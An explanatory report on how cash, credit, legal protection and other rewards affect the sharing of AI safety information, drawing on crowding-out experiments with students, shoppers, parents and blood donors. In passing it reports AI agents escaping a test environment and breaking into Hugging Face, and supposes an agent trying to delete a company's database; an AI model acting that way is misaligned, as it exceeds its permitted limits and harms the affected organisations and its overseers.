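# Reward and credit mechanisms for sharing AI safety information

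## Why AI safety information often goes unshared

Reward and credit mechanisms for AI safety information give people or organisations something in return for telling others what has gone wrong, or could go wrong, with an AI system. This may be cash, public credit, access to what others know, protection from lawsuits or an award from an employer. Software security has long relied on them. Thousands of organisations run disclosure programmes or pay bounties (cash for reports that meet published conditions), and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began to copy the practice in 2023 and 2024. The results so far are patchy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and judged the field "decades behind" software.

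AI safety information includes flaws, incidents, near misses and evaluation results. A flaw is a weakness in an AI system that could lead to harm, whether or not it has yet, such as a form of words that makes a chatbot ignore its safeguards. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not, such as an agent trying to delete a company's database and failing only because it lacks the password. Evaluation results are what developers and outside testers learn by probing a model,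 for instance how much help it gives with a cyberattack. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, while Longpre and colleagues use "incident" only for events that have already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy.

### Contributors and recipients

A contributor is a person or organisation that holds safety information and decides whether to share it. Developers hold the most, since they run the evaluations and keep the logs. Their employees see much of the same material and may disagree with the company about who else should have it. Outside researchers probe released models, often with expertise that the developer lacks. Users, from private individuals to hospitals and ministries, use the systems in settings that nobody tested. The Straits Times reported that Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister,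 told a meeting of government leaders on 28 October 2026 that knowledge about the most capable models comes from their developers. He added that governments and businesses also encounter serious failures and near misses, which they may have no existing duty to report.

Aviation shows how much an extra group of contributors can add to incident reporting. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reach the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports come through one central system, but air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports in the database and add detail to another 7% that others had filed. AI has no comparable coverage. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone, come from civil society, and Wei and Heim note that such databases often lack the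 facts engineers need to learn from a failure.

The recipient of safety information may be a developer, which can repair its own model; an exchange, which can warn its members; a database, which can make a pattern visible to everyone; or an authority, which can investigate. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) want government recipients to have tight information security, technical competence, the power and resources to act, and independence. They would also send much of the material to outside experts. At present, recipients rarely pass reports along. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or forward them to competitors whose models could plausibly have the same flaw.

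### Information sharing and incident reporting

People often use "information sharing" and "incident reporting" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes them most clearly. The Forum is a non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI run a voluntary sharing agreement. Its issue brief defines information sharing as an ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. This exchange usually runs both ways, and it anticipates risks instead of waiting for a particular event. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body that a qualifying incident has occurred. It usually runs one way, from company to authority, and the law usually requires it, though a company may also report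 by choice.

Mandatory reporting and voluntary sharing respond to different pressures. A legislature can punish a firm for failing to report a defined event, but it can hardly punish one for failing to volunteer a hunch, and near misses and early warning signs are mostly closer to hunches. The Forum warns that if joining a sharing group exposes members to reporting duties, they will "rationally limit what they share". It favours narrow legal triggers, as one would expect from a body that speaks for the companies that reporting laws would bind. Wei and Heim, however, draw a similar distinction after studying nine safety-critical American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. They found that systems rarely combine learning with accountability, because the prospect of a fine deters the people whose candour the learning depends on.

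Mandatory reporting laws do not cover every serious incident. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The public learned of that and other recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and the companies that rogue agents had breached.

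An outside researcher's message to a developer doesn't neatly fit either definition. It goes one way, like an incident report, but it isn't legally required or sent to an authority. As with sharing between companies, it depends on someone deciding it is worth the effort.

### Safety information as a public good

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less of it for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Safety information fully meets the first condition, because a company that uses a report of a flaw to patch its model leaves the report just as available to other companies. It only partly meets the second, because anyone can act on a flaw once somebody publishes it, but a closed group can keep its findings among its members.

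The benefits of sharing safety information spread unusually widely in AI because a failure in one model may well carry over to others, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out. The person who finds such a flaw does all the work of discovering, documenting and reporting it, while most of the benefit goes to several companies and their customers. Each company can also see that it will gain from what others disclose whether or not it discloses anything itself. Economists use the term free riding for using what others share while contributing little or nothing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that firms probably undersupply exploratory safety research because it has large spillovers and upfront costs that stay the same however few people use the results. Reporting a flaw also has fixed upfront costs, though smaller ones.

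Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, say that failures or attacks that one organisation discovers often remain unknown to others until they recur. The information can also become outdated quickly, since a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months as models change. The paper draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and specialists, and its claim about recurrence is expert judgement rather than a count. Some of its authors disclose that they work for firms selling AI security services that its recommendations could favour. Still, the claim fits what Longpre and colleagues found about developers keeping reports to themselves. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, says that developers would learn faster from failures and repeat fewer mistakes if they exchanged information about incidents and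 near misses.

### What sharing costs the contributor

The most common burden of sharing safety information is the time it takes. The forms that Longpre and colleagues examined range from 7 fields, on OpenAI's security form, to 53, on a form run by the American research organisation MITRE. Researchers asked them where to report flaws that affected several developers' models, and the answer was often several systems, each with its own form and expectations. Longer forms can be useful, because a developer that knows the exact model version and access route can fix the problem sooner. Longpre and colleagues think that the burden of duplicate forms "likely dampens reporting", but they base this on consultations with 49 experts, not on measured reporting rates.

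Legal risk discourages both outsiders and companies from sharing safety information. Only 3 of the 12 systems let a contributor stay anonymous. The risk is greatest when the evidence itself is illegal. A researcher who keeps or submits child sexual abuse material produced by an image model may commit an offence, and few of the systems give any guidance about this. Kolt and colleagues list liability for whatever a disclosure reveals as a deterrent for developers, and add that a duty to disclose test results may lead some firms to test less rigorously.

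Companies that talk to competitors about safety have to consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter safety collaboration, even where the fear has little legal basis. Companies now have an actual lawsuit to consider. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes a suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and the rate at which they improve. The suit concerns an alleged slowdown, not an exchange of information about flaws, but company lawyers will probably know about it when they decide whether engineers may meet their counterparts at a rival.

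Disclosure can also damage reputations. A developer that reports an incident may look less safe than a rival that had the same incident and kept quiet, and an employee who raises a problem may lose the goodwill of managers and colleagues. Disclosure can help rivals too, because incident logs can reveal unreleased capabilities or methods, and a company that has paid to find a flaw gives the finding to firms that paid nothing. Kolt and colleagues observe that developers may withhold information unless they have some assurance that competitors will run the same risks.

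Finally, somebody may misuse the details. Criminals could intercept a precise account of how to defeat a safeguard and follow it, or a recipient could abuse it. The harm would fall mainly on the public, so this risk deters contributors only as far as they care about the public or expect to be blamed. The risk can also justify some silence, since it may be sensible to tell only the developer until a fix exists.

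### A rule for the decision to share

These considerations fit into one inequality. A contributor shares when

V + R > E + H

where V is the intrinsic value of sharing, R the reward, E the effort and H the expected harm to the contributor from sharing. Intrinsic value reflects intrinsic motivation, the willingness to contribute for the sake of the task or the good it does, without an outside reward. Both R and H are expected amounts: a $1,000 bounty that one report in five earns counts as $200, and a 2% chance of losing $15,000 counts as $300. The benefit to everyone else appears nowhere in the inequality, except as far as the contributor happens to care about it and so has a higher V. That omission is the public-good problem in algebraic form.

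Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that disables the safeguards of five companies' models. All the numbers in this example are invented. She values her time at $50 an hour, and she would need eight hours to document the flaw and two more to fill in each company's form. She thinks there is a 2% chance that any given company would ban her and threaten legal action, which would cost her $15,000. Telling the first company is worth $700 to her, because somebody can then start on a fix. Telling each additional company is worth $200.

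| | First company | Each further company |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic value (V) | $700 | $200 |
| Effort (E) | $500 | $100 |
| Expected harm (H) | $300 | $300 |
| Balance with no reward | −$100 | −$200 |

She tells nobody. Reporting to all five companies would have cost her $2,400 in time and risk, but it would have saved them $50,000 in total if each could have avoided $10,000 of damage by knowing.

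If each company offers a guaranteed $150, she reports to one and stops, because each further report would still leave her $50 short. At $250 she reports to all five, and the companies pay $1,250 in total. A credible promise from all five not to ban or sue her removes the $300 of expected harm and also produces five reports, without any payment. A single form that reaches all five companies saves her $400 of effort, but she still doesn't report, because her total intrinsic value of $1,500 is less than the remaining $2,000 of effort and expected harm. These numbers are invented, and others would favour the single form. In real cases too, a remedy works only if the term it affects is large enough to change the contributor's decision, and that term differs between contributors. For a developer with a damaging incident to disclose, H may run to millions, and a bounty sized for individual researchers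 would not change its decision.

Five kinds of reward affect the inequality. Cash raises R, usually as a contingent payment, which the contributor receives only on delivering the contribution. Credit raises R by improving the contributor's reputation, and much of its value comes from priority, or recognition as the first to find or report something. Reciprocal access raises R by giving contributors other people's information. Under the principle that Kolt and colleagues propose, only developers that contribute receive anything. Reciprocal access can also lower H, since rivals expose themselves in the same way. Legal protection only lowers H, usually through a safe harbour, a promise that a person or firm meeting stated conditions will not be sued or punished for specified conduct. Employee awards raise R, and they may lower H if staff take them as evidence that the employer wants to hear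 bad news.

None of the five reduces E, but better reporting tools can, such as the system that Longpre and colleagues built to send one report to many recipients. The inequality also treats its terms as independent, which is doubtful for V and R. An outside reward or penalty can reduce intrinsic motivation, an effect called crowding out, so a payment can lower V by more than it adds to R.

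## How a small payment can reduce contribution

When a reward crowds out intrinsic motivation, whoever offers it can end up receiving less information than if they had offered nothing. The researcher who found a flaw in five companies' models needed another $100 of benefit to make reporting it to the first company worthwhile. A $150 bounty closes that gap if the report is still worth $700 to her for its own sake. If the offer reduces that value by $200, she ends up $150 short instead of $100. The experiments that persuaded economists to take this possibility seriously involved students, schoolchildren, shoppers and parents, not software, and the sums were mostly tiny.

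### Test answers and charity collections

*Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reported two experiments in Israel. In the first, 160 students at the University of Haifa had 45 minutes to answer 50 university admissions test questions, chosen to depend more on effort than on knowledge. Every student received 60 shekels for turning up. One group of 40 was offered nothing more, while three other groups of 40 were offered 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. A shekel was then worth about 27 US cents, so the lowest rate was less than 3 cents an answer.

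The second experiment used Israel's donation days, when pupils go door to door collecting for a charity. In it, 180 pupils of about 16 worked in pairs, with 30 pairs in each of three groups. All of them heard a talk about why the cause mattered and were told that the amount each pair collected would be made public. One group was unpaid, another received 1% of what it collected, and the third received 10%.

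| | No payment | Smallest payment | Next payment | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correct answers out of 50 | 28.4 | 23.1 (0.1 shekel each) | 34.7 (1 shekel each) | 34.1 (3 shekels each) |
| Mean shekels collected per pair | 238.67 | 153.67 (1%) | 219.33 (10%) | – |

In both experiments, the people offered the smallest payment did worst. Among those who were paid, a higher rate generally brought better results, as standard economics predicts, although test scores stopped rising at 1 shekel. The pupils paid a 10% commission still collected slightly less than the unpaid pupils. If the charity had paid that commission out of the donations, it would have kept about 197 shekels per pair, compared with 239 from the unpaid pairs.

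The statistical evidence for the two drops is weaker than their fame suggests. If the small payment had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large about 9% of the time in the test and 10% of the time in the collection. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%. In the collection, the 30 pairs on each rate also came from only two groups of pupils, so one unenthusiastic group could have lowered an average substantially.

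An earlier version of the paper, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), *Pay Enough*, lists every participant's result, which shows where the drops came from. Eight of the students paid at the 0.1 shekel rate got no answers right, compared with four of the unpaid students. Eleven scored below 16, compared with six unpaid students and none at the two higher rates. Among students who scored at least 16, the 0.1 shekel group averaged 30.7 and the unpaid group 33.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the collection, nine of the 30 pairs paid 1% brought back nothing, compared with three unpaid pairs and two paid 10%. The small payment seems to have lowered results largely by making some people give up. That doesn't seem to explain the whole drop, since the ten best pairs paid 1% averaged 316 shekels and the ten best unpaid pairs averaged 439. For safety information, giving up is more worrying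 than trying less hard, because a contributor mostly decides whether to send a report, not how much effort to put into it.

People who set rewards do not seem to expect a small payment to reduce contribution. Gneezy and Rustichini asked another 53 students to act as employers. Each would earn 1 shekel for every correct answer a test-taker gave, and could choose to give the test-taker 0.1 shekel of it. Forty-six chose to pay. Based on the average scores, an employer who paid would have kept about 21 shekels, and one who did not would have kept about 28. In the charity version, 19 of 25 students gave up a fifth of their own commission to be matched with a pair paid a 1% commission instead of an unpaid pair.

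### Money promised and money enclosed

Uri Gneezy and Pedro Rey-Biel ran a much larger test, published in 2014, with an American chain store. According to BSE Focus' *Where is the incentive sweet spot?*, the store mailed a 15-minute survey to 7,250 members of its customer club, who didn't know they were part of an experiment. Some letters included no offer of payment. Nearly half contained cash that customers could keep without answering, and the rest promised money on completion (a contingent payment). The sums ranged from $1 to $30.

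When offered no money, 7.6% of customers replied. Compared with that baseline, including a dollar in the envelope raised the response rate to 15.6%, while promising a dollar for completing the survey lowered it to 3.3%. The lower rate is hard to explain if people simply add a reward to their other reasons for replying, because anyone willing to fill in the survey for nothing could have collected the dollar as well. Customers did not choose which letter they got and had no experimenter in the room to please, so this is better evidence of a real drop than the Israeli test scores.

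Response rates rose with the amount whether the cash was enclosed or promised, but much more steeply when it was promised. Enclosed cash brought more replies than promised cash at sums up to $15, and fewer above that. Gneezy and Rey-Biel suggest that only some people feel obliged to return a gift, and that a small gift is enough to move them while a bigger one has little effect on everyone else. A promise appeals to anyone who thinks the money is worth 15 minutes, and that group grows with the sum until it levels off at around $25.

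The offers compare differently on cost than on response rate. Each letter cost the store 60 cents to send and each reply another 55 cents, which puts the cost of a reply at about $8 when the letter offered nothing, $11 when it enclosed a dollar and $20 when it promised one. But averaged over all the sums, enclosed money cost $45 per reply and promised money $21, because most of the enclosed cash went to people who never answered. Among the promises, $3 had the lowest cost per reply. A store that only wanted the cheapest replies would have done best to offer nothing, although it would have used up its list of customers faster.

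AI developers would struggle to enclose a dollar as the store did, because the store had a list of customers and a developer rarely knows who will find the next flaw. The nearest equivalent is probably to give known researchers something useful in advance, such as free use of a model, without requiring them to find anything.

### A fine that made parents later

Penalties can crowd out motivation too. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa where some parents collected their children after the 4 p.m. closing time, so a teacher had to stay behind. For four weeks, research assistants only recorded late arrivals. Six randomly selected centres then posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who came ten or more minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. After twelve weeks the six centres withdrew the fine without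 giving a reason, and the recording continued for another four weeks.

| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine and stayed high after the centres removed it. The rise took a few weeks, with an average of 12.3 late arrivals in the first four weeks of the fine, which suggests that parents were testing how the centres would react. The 10-shekel fine was small, but it was roughly the going rate for the extra care, since a babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came after 4.30.

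The published table in Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* omits a centre that appears in the 1998 draft. Late arrivals at this centre, the seventh with a fine, barely changed, from 6.25 a week to 6.3. The published version reports that two of the original twelve centres had incomplete records, while the draft mentions only one. The main result holds with the seventh centre included, since the average still rises from 7.8 to 14.9, but with so few centres each one can noticeably affect the average.

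Later work has not always found the same effect. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) turned the study into a survey that asked people what they would do in a similar situation. In their answers, fines deterred them with very little crowding out, and they returned to their original behaviour once the fine ended. Answers about a hypothetical nursery are weaker evidence than records of what parents did, but they are a reason not to treat the Haifa result as a general law.

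A French town got the opposite result with real parents. From January 2013, Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, fined people who collected children late from its 32 after-school centres. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) found that late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. Deschamps and Pénin point to several differences from Haifa. A working group that included parents helped design the scheme, and the town justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff rather than by its cost. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The study compares one year with the next and has no group of centres without a fine, so something else may have contributed to the fall. Lateness was also rarer to begin with, at 0.6% of pickups against roughly 5% in the Haifa centres that introduced the fine.

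Under an incident reporting law, a company could see a small flat penalty for a late report as the price of reporting late, particularly if it had previously feared something worse.

### Four explanations

The first explanation is that a payment conveys information. A token sum may suggest that the payer thinks little of the work. A $20 bounty for a flaw that puts millions of users at risk would make it seem that the developer doesn't much care about such flaws. Alternatively, an offer of money may suggest that the work is unpleasant or difficult, since people don't need payment to do what they enjoy.

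Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, turned this idea into a model. In simplified form, a contributor expects to gain θG from trying, where θ is her chance of success and G is what success is worth to her. She tries if

θG + R > E

where R is the reward and E the effort, as before. The recipient also gains if she succeeds, so it wants her to try. It knows more than she does about the task, perhaps how much effort it takes, and she knows that it knows. She therefore treats the offer of a reward as a clue.

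Suppose that θG is 50 and that the task requires effort of either 20 or 60, with equal probability. She expects it to require 40, so she would do it unpaid. Suppose also that recipients offer money only for the hard version. If they offer 5, she infers that the effort is 60 and refuses, because her total benefit would be only 55. If they offer 15, she does the task, but she refuses when the recipient later asks her to repeat it unpaid, because she now knows that it requires 60. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that rewards encourage effort weakly in the short run and discourage it in the long run.

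A recipient that understood her reasoning would never offer the 5, so the model explains harm after a reward ends better than it explains an immediate drop like the one in the Haifa test. The model predicts an immediate drop only if the recipient misjudges the offer, as most of the student employers did.

Gneezy and Rustichini prefer a second explanation, in which payment turns a favour into a trade. Students who have received 60 shekels and hear nothing more about money may feel that they owe the experimenters an honest effort. Once each answer has a price, students work to earn money, and 0.1 shekel is poor pay. On this view, students offered a very small payment per answer make less effort than those who hear nothing about payment, but effort rises with the amount and passes the unpaid level somewhere between 0.1 and 1 shekel an answer. A payment can be too low in this sense without being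 small in absolute terms. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that a professor given a smaller office might resent an extra $200 a month as compensation more than getting nothing.

The same account fits the day-care centres. Parents tried not to abuse the teacher's extra time when they thought of it as a kindness, but bought as much as they wanted when they thought of it as a service. To explain why parents didn't become more punctual when the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They concede that a theory with three norms for three facts is not elegant.

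Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which the parents are entirely selfish. The original contract didn't mention lateness, so parents could imagine that a centre might expel their child if they came late too often. They learned from the fine that the centre was lenient and that the worst they faced was 10 shekels. Removing the fine didn't bring back the fear. Gneezy and Rustichini admit that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. If the selfish explanation is right, the fine replaced a vague threat with a small, certain one and did not crowd out any intrinsic motivation, because the parents had none.

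A third possibility is that payment spoils the contributor's image. In Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), people differ in how much they care about others and how much they care about money, and they want to look altruistic and not greedy. Leaving out the more technical parts, a person contributes when

V + R + I > E

where I is the value of what contributing leads others to think of her. Without payment, the obvious reason to contribute is concern for others, so I is high. Payment supplies a second possible reason. Suppose that a reputation for public spirit is worth 30 to her, and that a payment of 10 attracts enough people who want the money that onlookers give her only an even chance of having a better motive. I falls to 15, so she gains 10 and loses 15. The audience can be herself, because the model also covers self-respect.

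The last explanation comes from the psychologist Edward Deci, who argued that people do things for their own sake in order to feel competent and in charge of their actions. A payment that depends on performance can feel like control by someone else. In a 1971 experiment, he let students play with a puzzle over three sessions and paid one group for solving it in the second. In the third session he paid no one, and the group he had paid earlier spent less of its free time on the puzzle than the other students. Gneezy and Rustichini, reviewing later experiments, report that money reduced interest when it depended on performance, but not when it was a fixed sum or came as a surprise. They also report that praise increased interest. These studies mostly measured what people did after the payment had ended, so they provide little evidence of how well people perform while they can still earn it.

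The explanations make different predictions.

| Cause | When the loss should be greatest | What should reduce it | When the payment ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news about the task | The contributor thinks that the recipient knows more | Independent information about the task | The bad news remains |
| A favour becomes a trade | Any payment per contribution, even a tiny one | A gift without conditions | The contributor may still see a trade |
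| A spoiled image | Others can see the payment | Private payment, or a visible way to refuse it | The good image can return |
| Control | Payment depends closely on performance | A fixed or unexpected payment, or a say in the rules | Interest stays lower |

The mail survey fits the trade and control explanations best. The task took 15 minutes and the payment was a dollar in both conditions, but the dollar deterred customers only when they had to earn it. Image is a poor explanation of the test scores because the students received their money privately, though some may have cared about their self-image. It is a more plausible explanation for the charity collection, where the results were public. The French scheme differed from the Haifa one in that parents had a say, the town stressed the effect on staff, and parents could face a penalty worse than a fine. These differences bear on several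 explanations, so the scheme's success cannot show which difference mattered.

Dessí and Rustichini (2011), in *Work for Image and Work for Pay*, tried to separate the first two explanations by giving 278 students in Toulouse an IQ test of 27 questions. One group received 15 euros and heard nothing about payment per answer. A second received the 15 euros plus one cent per correct answer, and a third received one euro per answer and no fixed fee. A fourth received the 15 euros and could choose whether to take the extra cent. People who choose their own payment learn nothing from it about the task, so those who opt for the cent should do better than those who have it imposed on them if bad news causes the drop, and equally badly if trade causes it.

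Scores did not drop at the small payment. The students averaged 18.0 correct answers with no payment per answer, 18.2 at an imposed rate of one cent and 19.4 at one euro, differences small enough to be due to chance. Dessí and Rustichini still think the trade explanation fits their results best, but an experiment that found no drop is weak evidence about what causes one. They suggest that most students probably wanted to do well whatever they earned, because the test was unfamiliar and they took it alongside their peers. In a second experiment, which drew attention to payment, higher rates improved scores. Researchers who look for flaws in AI models out of curiosity or rivalry may be equally indifferent to a token sum, at least the first time they are offered one.

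### The break-even payment

An example with invented numbers shows how large a payment must be to make up for the motivation it removes. The intrinsic value that 100 potential contributors get from reporting, V, is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The effort of reporting offsets 40 of that value for each person, and nobody expects any harm from reporting. Without payment, the 60 people with V above 40 report.

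Now let any payment, however small, remove 20 from everyone's intrinsic value. A person offered R reports if

V − 20 + R > 40

or in other words if V is above 60 − R. The number who report is therefore 40 + R, until everyone does.

| Payment | People who report | Change from no payment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | – | 0 |
| 5 | 45 | −15 | 225 |
| 20 | 60 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 50 | 90 | +30 | 4,500 |

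With no payment, the recipient gets 60 reports. If it pays 5 per report, it spends 225 and gets only 45. If it pays 20, it spends 1,200 and gets 60 again. Only a payment above 20 brings in more reports than paying nothing.

Even a payment well above that level is expensive for what it adds. A payment of 50 brings in 30 more reports at a total cost of 4,500, or 150 per additional report, because the recipient also pays the 60 people who would have reported for nothing. Without crowding out, a payment of 30 would have produced the same 90 reports for 2,700. Paying 50 may still be worthwhile if each additional report is worth more than 150 to the recipient.

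The fixed loss of 20 is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic easy. It corresponds roughly to the trade explanation, in which mentioning money reduces intrinsic value by the same amount whatever the size of the payment. Other assumptions give different results. Suppose instead that payment halves each person's intrinsic value. The break-even point is still 20, because someone with a value of 40 still loses 20, but a payment of 5 now leaves only 30 people reporting, and a payment of 40 brings in all 100. Every payment would help if the loss were always half the payment, but none would if the loss were always larger than the payment.

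In the first two cases, the break-even point depends on the loss to people who were only just willing to report unpaid. People with a very high V report regardless, and those with a very low V were never going to report. A recipient would need to know how strongly the people in between react to money, and the evidence on this conflicts. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* (2023), an experiment with members of the public, started from the prediction that crowding out is more likely when motivation is already high. The Toulouse students seem to have been highly motivated, yet a cent had no visible effect on their scores.

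The experiments do not provide a figure that a developer could use. The break-even rate was between 0.1 and 1 shekel per answer in the Haifa test, while in the charity collection even 10% may have been too little. A $500 bounty might seem generous to a student but slightly insulting to a consultant who earns that in an hour or two. A developer could find its own break-even point by comparing reports from similar groups of researchers offered nothing, a little and a lot. A developer that has always paid bounties has no record of how many people would have reported for nothing.

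## When payment erodes voluntary effort and when it adds to it

Some of the largest experiments on whether payment discourages voluntary effort involve blood donation. Like people who report AI flaws, blood donors give up time mainly for the benefit of strangers. Blood banks also record who turns up and whether the blood is fit to use, so researchers can measure the quality of donations as well as their number.

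### Blood donation

The debate began with *The Gift Relationship*, a 1970 book in which the British social scientist Richard Titmuss compared Britain's unpaid blood donors with an American system that relied mostly on paid ones. He argued that paid donors have a reason to hide illnesses that would disqualify them, so a paid system collects worse blood, wastes more of it and costs more per unit. Many economists credit him with predicting that payment would also reduce how much blood people give. *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) says he never predicted this, but *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review by the economist Nicola Lacetera in IZA World of Labor, says he did expect rewards to drive out altruistic donors. Later researchers have mostly tested the prediction about quantity.

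In the best-known test, *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), Mellström and Johannesson invited 262 students in Gothenburg to take the health examination that Sweden requires of new blood donors. None of the students had given blood in the previous five years. One group was offered no payment, a second could earn 50 kronor (about $7), and a third could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity.

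| Students who agreed to the examination | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor to keep or give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 262 | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| 153 women | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| 109 men | About a third | About a third | About a third |

The overall drop from 43% to 33% could easily be due to chance. If the groups were about equal in size, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of 24 percentage points to a rise of 4. The drop among women is harder to dismiss, but Mellström and Johannesson had no hypothesis about gender before they saw the results. When they adjusted for which faculty the students came from, the drop was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Niza and colleagues say that larger studies did not find the same difference between men and women.

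The American studies are much bigger. *Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) combined records from nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives with a field experiment. Rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them further, without raising the share of donors who were ineligible. *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), by the same economists, reports an experiment with nearly 100,000 people, some of whom were offered a gift card worth $5, $10 or $15 for coming to give blood. The offers increased donations, and larger offers increased them more.

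A substantial share of the extra donors at drives with rewards would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive without them, so the total number of donors rose by less than the increase at those drives. AI bounties could have the same problem. Suppose a developer's bounty raises the number of reports it receives from 100 to 150, but 30 of the extra reports come from researchers who would otherwise have found flaws in a rival's model. Only 20 of the 50 extra reports are then a net gain for the public.

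Reviewers of this evidence have reached different conclusions. Niza and colleagues pooled five randomised studies and estimated that a reward raised the odds of donating by 22%, with a margin of error from a 9% fall to a 63% rise. They concluded that rewards have no impact, although a range that wide doesn't rule out a useful increase. Mario Macis, one of the economists behind the Red Cross studies, counted 19 rewards in field research and found that 18 had increased donations. His count includes several of his own studies, as well as studies without random assignment, which Niza and colleagues excluded. Neither review found that rewards generally reduce donations.

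Macis and Lacetera offer several reasons why Gothenburg and similar studies had the opposite result. The Red Cross donors didn't know they were part of an experiment, so they may have worried less about looking greedy. They received gift cards, which they could take as thanks, and usually got them for turning up, even if they couldn't give blood. Lacetera adds that most studies with negative results relied on what people said they would do, not what they did. That criticism doesn't apply to the Gothenburg students, who took a bus to a hospital and had a real examination. But they knew the study was about blood donation, and Sweden doesn't allow payment to donors, so the cash offer may have seemed odd to them. No experiment has varied all these features separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

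An AI bounty resembles the Gothenburg offer because it pays cash for a completed task, and the Red Cross offer because it is familiar, at least to security researchers. Unlike the Red Cross, which rewarded people for turning up, developers usually pay nothing for an invalid report.

### Interest, quantity and quality

Economists and psychologists often mean different things by crowding out. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* explains that economists look at what people do while a reward is on offer, whereas psychologists usually look at what they do once it is gone. A bounty could therefore increase reports while it runs, which an economist would count as a success, but leave researchers less willing to report without pay after it ends.

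The main psychological evidence comes from a 1999 analysis of 128 experiments by Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan. When people were rewarded for completing a task, their willingness to continue it unpaid fell by 0.36 standard deviations, while their reported interest in it fell by only 0.17. Rewards therefore seem to affect behaviour more than reported interest. Praise increased both measures by about 0.3 standard deviations.

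Answers to hypothetical questions are even less reliable. In a Swiss survey, the share of people who said they would accept a nuclear waste site near their homes fell from about 50% to about 25% when the question included compensation, but people often misjudge how they will react. Macis notes that free cholesterol tests were among the most popular rewards in surveys of blood donors, but they were the only reward in his count that failed to increase donations. If a developer asks researchers whether a bounty would put them off, their answers may reflect how they want to appear more than what they would do.

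Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford (2014) pooled 183 studies of performance at work, in school and elsewhere. They found that incentives better predicted how much people produced, while intrinsic motivation better predicted how well they did it. Much of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that payment makes work worse, but it does suggest that counting reports is a poor way to judge a bounty, since a useful report depends on someone taking the trouble to establish exactly how the failure happened.

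Blood donation studies test quality more directly, though in a limited way. In a three-month Swiss experiment with more than 10,000 previous donors, Goette and Stutzer, in *Blood Donations and Incentives*, found that a free cholesterol test slightly increased the share of blood that had to be thrown away. The gift cards in the Red Cross study had no such effect. Niza and colleagues point out that both studies involved existing donors, while Titmuss was mostly worried about the new donors whom payment would attract.

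Attempts to reproduce the early experiments have had mixed results. *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives* (Huffman and Bognanno, 2018) notes that one of Deci's 1971 studies, in which students wrote headlines for a student newspaper, had only eight participants and measured their speed rather than the quality of the headlines. It also describes a field test by Constança Esteves-Sorenson and Robert Broce (2016), who recruited students willing to taste and rate cookies for free, a task people were likely to enjoy. Paying them and then stopping did not reduce their effort. The Toulouse students who took an IQ test for a cent an answer didn't do worse either. Neither test exactly repeated an earlier experiment, but if crowding out were a general law, it should have appeared more often.

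### The size of the payment

The Haifa experiments suggest that small payments are the ones that erode voluntary effort, and the result for the promised dollar in the American mail survey supports that view. A field experiment in Argentina partly supports it too. *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives* (Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues) found that only the more valuable rewards brought in more blood donors. The smaller rewards seem to have had no effect, rather than putting donors off.

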